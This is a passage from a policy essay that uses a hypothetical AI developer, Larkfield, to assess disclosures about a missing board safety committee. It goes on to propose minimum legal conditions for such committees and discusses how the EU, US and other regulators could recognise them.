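> The code recommends a safety committee of at least three independent directors. Larkfield has had no safety committee since 4 May 2026, when two of the three members left the board. Only three of the remaining seven directors are independent. All three sit on the audit committee, and none has experience of testing AI models. They decided that they could not serve properly on both committees. They have instead hired three outside researchers, who review each risk report and meet the company's evaluators without executives present. The researchers cannot stop a release, so the board could overrule them under commercial pressure. To reduce that risk, Larkfield will not release a model over their objection unless all three independent directors first agree in writing. The board expects to appoint two directors and re-form the committee by 31 March 2027.

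The boilerplate version fails almost all of the FRC's tests. It is easy to read, but it doesn't mention the recommendation, give a reason, describe a risk or set a date, so readers can't tell from it whether the company has excellent oversight or none.

The specific version meets every test, at least in form, but its rationale is open to challenge. A company as rich as Larkfield should not need almost eleven months to find two directors, and three directors who are too busy to oversee safety might also be too busy to judge an objection from the researchers. The arrangement also covers releases but not internal use. An investor or a regulator could raise each of these points because Larkfield supplied the facts. But nobody has checked those facts, and the code alone would not require anyone to.

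Hardly anyone except the EU's AI Office could act on the weak version. Larkfield's other shareholders could complain or sell, but could not outvote the founder. The OECD would publish the weak version without a grade, Japan could offer guidance, and Britain has no regulator for the purpose. California's Attorney General could sue over a materially false statement, but would struggle to prove that the board did not "consider" its arrangements appropriate. If Larkfield had signed the EU code, the AI Office could ask who was responsible for oversight and whether that person or body had the resources to do the job. If it had not signed, Larkfield would have to show that its own measures satisfied the Act, which it could not do with three sentences about commitment.

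### What the financial evidence supports

The evidence from listed companies suggests that Larkfield would form a committee if refusing to have one became awkward, and would explain itself badly if no reader could act on a poor explanation. It does not show that the committee would work well.

None of this evidence concerns accidents. Frontier developers have had too few safety committees, for too short a time, for anyone to measure whether a committee prevents harm. The case for one is inferred from audit committees. That inference is sound on conflicts of interest but weaker on competence, because a model evaluator often has no agreed standard like the accounting standards an auditor can cite when a finance director disagrees.

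Fauver and colleagues' finding in favour of codes may be correct for ordinary companies, but it is a poor guide here because it rests on market value, which leaves out most of the harm to outsiders. A safety committee that held back a profitable but dangerous model would be doing its job, yet it would lower Larkfield's value. Share returns can mislead about ownership for the same reason. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, according to data Lichtenberg cites. These returns show that investors can do well without a say, but they don't measure the public's safety.

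### A short minimum that other countries can recognise

The best fit for Larkfield is a short legal minimum in its home country, with explained detail above it and recognition abroad. The minimum should cover what audit committee law covers, adapted to models:

- No executive sits on the committee, and neither managers nor a controlling founder can remove a member.
- The committee chooses the outside evaluators, sets their pay and meets them without executives present.
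- Employees can take concerns about safety to it directly.
- It can stop a release or a dangerous internal use, and anyone with the power to overrule it must give written reasons to the regulator first.

A code could cover the rest, including the committee's size, its expertise and how it works with a parent trust or foundation. Larkfield would send its explanations on these points to a regulator that could reject them, and would publish a version without sensitive details.

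The same four conditions could serve as the test for recognition. OpenAI's committee can stop releases, but it would need to be clear who can remove its members. Anthropic would have to give its safety and risk committee a decision that the chief executive and one other officer now make. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's filing denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management, so the trust could not stand in for the committee.

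This plan's weakness is that the United States must act first, and none of the three main federal proposals appears to require a safety committee. The EU does not have to wait, because its code already suggests a board committee or an independent body, and the AI Office could define "independent" by these conditions when the code is next revised. Larkfield could still refuse to sign, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that its own arrangement worked equally well. Britain and Japan could accept the same committee without passing a law that might make them lose access to new models.
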